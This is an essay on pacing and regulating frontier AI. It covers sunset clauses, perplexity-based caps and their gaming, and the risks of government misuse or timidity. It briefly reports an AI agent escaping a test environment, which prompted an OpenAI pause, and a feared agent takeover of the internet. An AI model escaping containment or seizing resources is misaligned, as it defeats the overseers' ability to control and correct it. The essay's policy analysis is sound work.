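A sunset clause makes a law expire unless the legislature renews it. This is attractive for a rule written in ignorance, since a bad rule disappears by itself. With earlier American laws, renewal has depended greatly on who wanted it. Congress banned many assault weapons in 1994 for ten years and let the ban lapse in 2004. It also set an expiry date for Section 702, a surveillance power it created in 2008, but renewed that power in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The intelligence agencies wanted to keep it and could explain to Congress what they would lose.

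An approval rule for frontier models would be more like the weapons ban. Wealthy companies would want it to lapse, while the people it protected might not know it had helped them. Congress also passes few laws of any kind, and Winter and Bullock count only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Giving a law an expiry date in the United States may therefore have the same effect as scheduling its repeal.

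One remedy is to let only the restriction expire. The agency, its staff and the reporting duties would continue, so a later Congress could restore the restriction without starting again. Another is to set a date for the approval rule to take effect unless legislators vote to postpone it, as the EU did with its high-risk duties in July 2026. They might well vote for delay every time, but each vote would leave a public record of who wanted it and why.

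### The pacing proposals of 2026

The heads of two leading developers have also proposed limits. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared political institutions in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. In September he went further and called on the industry to slow down.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Amodei wanted developers to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm that they had, rather than stop altogether. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators desks, badges and access close to that of its own risk staff, and to leave them free to publish. Amodei also asked the US government to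 let competitors discuss safety without breaking antitrust law. Constantin points out that the EU already required much of the safety work, including adversarial testing and incident reports. However, EU law does not require developers to slow down.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and that it had put off its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

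The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI, so these limits are meant to rise. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. The proposal does not specify where that limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. It also lacks the regulator that economic theory's adaptive speed limit needs to set and enforce the ceiling.

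### Kaplan's objections to perplexity

OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one. If a model always gives the correct word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. Researchers often use the logarithm instead, which they call loss:

loss = −(average of ln p)

perplexity = e^loss

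Here p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. In the example, the loss is ln 4, or about 1.39. Better models have lower loss.

Perplexity has an advantage over computing power as a basis for limits. A comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) suggests that a more efficient pretraining method lowers a model's loss even if the developer uses no more chips. A limit based on perplexity would therefore capture some of the progress that makes Barnett's limit less effective over time.

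Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing his company's figures and offering to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage of training that follows pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic's reply warned that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and would give them time to find better training methods. Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, but results from OpenAI's own models support his point. GPT-4o and the later o3 had about the same loss, yet o3 scored 149 for capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

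Developers could also game the perplexity measure. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was. They still think a cap on perplexity would be good, though worse than other ways of slowing down.

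Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives some idea of how much a cap might slow progress. It estimates that among open-weight models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If this holds for the leading developers, two years under a cap would bring about as much progress as one year without it. A cap could easily slow progress less than this, because developers would put far more effort into everything it did not cover. Halving the pace would still be a considerable achievement for such a crude rule.

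Nobody knows where to set the cap either. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. At the old pace, a developer would have taken more than two years to reach a cap set 0.05 below its current loss. At the new pace it would take less than four months, possibly before the participants had agreed on who should verify compliance.

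Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three other measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a developer divides its computing power. These are closer to what people worry about, but they are harder to turn into a single limit. They also depend on records the developer keeps, so they would be of little use without the outside evaluators.

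### Whether governments would misuse new powers

All these proposals give somebody more power, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows why that worries people. Winter and Bullock thought the government was abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime. They also saw that in a real emergency, officials might need to quickly take the same steps, such as removing a company from military supply chains or forcing it to change a model.

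They respond by choosing powers that are hard to abuse, and they deliberately left broader emergency powers off their list. They want elected politicians to oversee the agencies, and they suggest that officials use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. In a shorter statement of the case, Bullock (2026) concedes that he cannot promise nobody will abuse the new authorities.

The reply works well for incident reports and whistleblower protection, which would be hard to use against a political enemy. It works less well for flexible definitions, because an agency could redefine "frontier model" to target one company it dislikes. Barnett's chip tracking deserves more suspicion than he gives it. If chips have to prove their location to work, whoever runs the system may be able to switch off a critic's data centre. An agency could also abuse the approval rule by leaving an application unanswered.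 Deadlines, written reasons and a right of appeal would make this harder.

Callander's suggestion of an independent agency has become less reassuring in the United States. A reader commenting on Bullock's article points out that in June 2026 the Supreme Court ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, whose members the president can now fire at will. Congress might not be able to protect a new AI agency any better.

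Voluntary pacing creates a new danger, because companies that may legally discuss how fast to develop their models could also agree to keep smaller rivals out. An antitrust waiver should therefore cover only specified safety topics and require an official to be present.

But a government denied new powers can still misuse the ones it has. The Pentagon relied on two supply-chain laws that Congress wrote without frontier AI in mind. Giving officials a narrow power with a clear purpose may be safer than leaving them to improvise with a broad one.

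### Whether anyone would dare to use them

The opposite worry is that governments won't use the powers. Pittsburgh had years of reports about the Fern Hollow Bridge and did not act on them. Another reader of Bullock's article made the same point about AI, that using the capacity to act is a separate and harder decision than building it. Winter and Bullock would have governments regulate when the need becomes clear, but they don't say how clear it has to be.

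Barnett thinks a worldwide limit needs credible punishment, which might ultimately include military force, and he recognises that leaders may be unwilling to threaten it. He replies that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably be worried enough to enforce the limit on others. But a leader could sincerely believe in the danger and still refuse to enforce the limit abroad, because restraining a company at home means losing money and votes, while attacking a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war.

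Domestic decisions require less courage, and there is some evidence that people will make them. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused work on its strongest models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment, at what the company called "a real competitive cost". Anthropic postponed a training run without an accident prompting it. But the companies imposed these short delays on themselves, whereas a regulator would have to impose a longer one on a company that could sue.

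Officials can stop a model more easily if the condition for stopping it was set in advance. An official who stops a model because it failed a published test is applying a rule, and so takes less personal risk than one who acts on a hunch. Setting the condition in advance also limits misuse, because an official who wants to punish a company has to show that the condition was met. Both benefits disappear if the test is poor.

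The rule also determines what happens to a model when officials are too timid to decide. If the agency can only withdraw models, the model stays on sale, whereas under the approval rule it waits. The approval rule therefore protects better against timidity, but it would also delay safe and useful models. Officials who expect more blame for one bad approval than for ten needless delays will tend to approve models slowly.

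A legislature could choose a different default for each kind of release. If a developer keeps a model on its own servers, the law could treat the agency's silence as approval after a fixed period, because the agency could still order a withdrawal later. If the developer wants to publish the weights, the law could treat silence as refusal, because nobody could undo a mistaken release.
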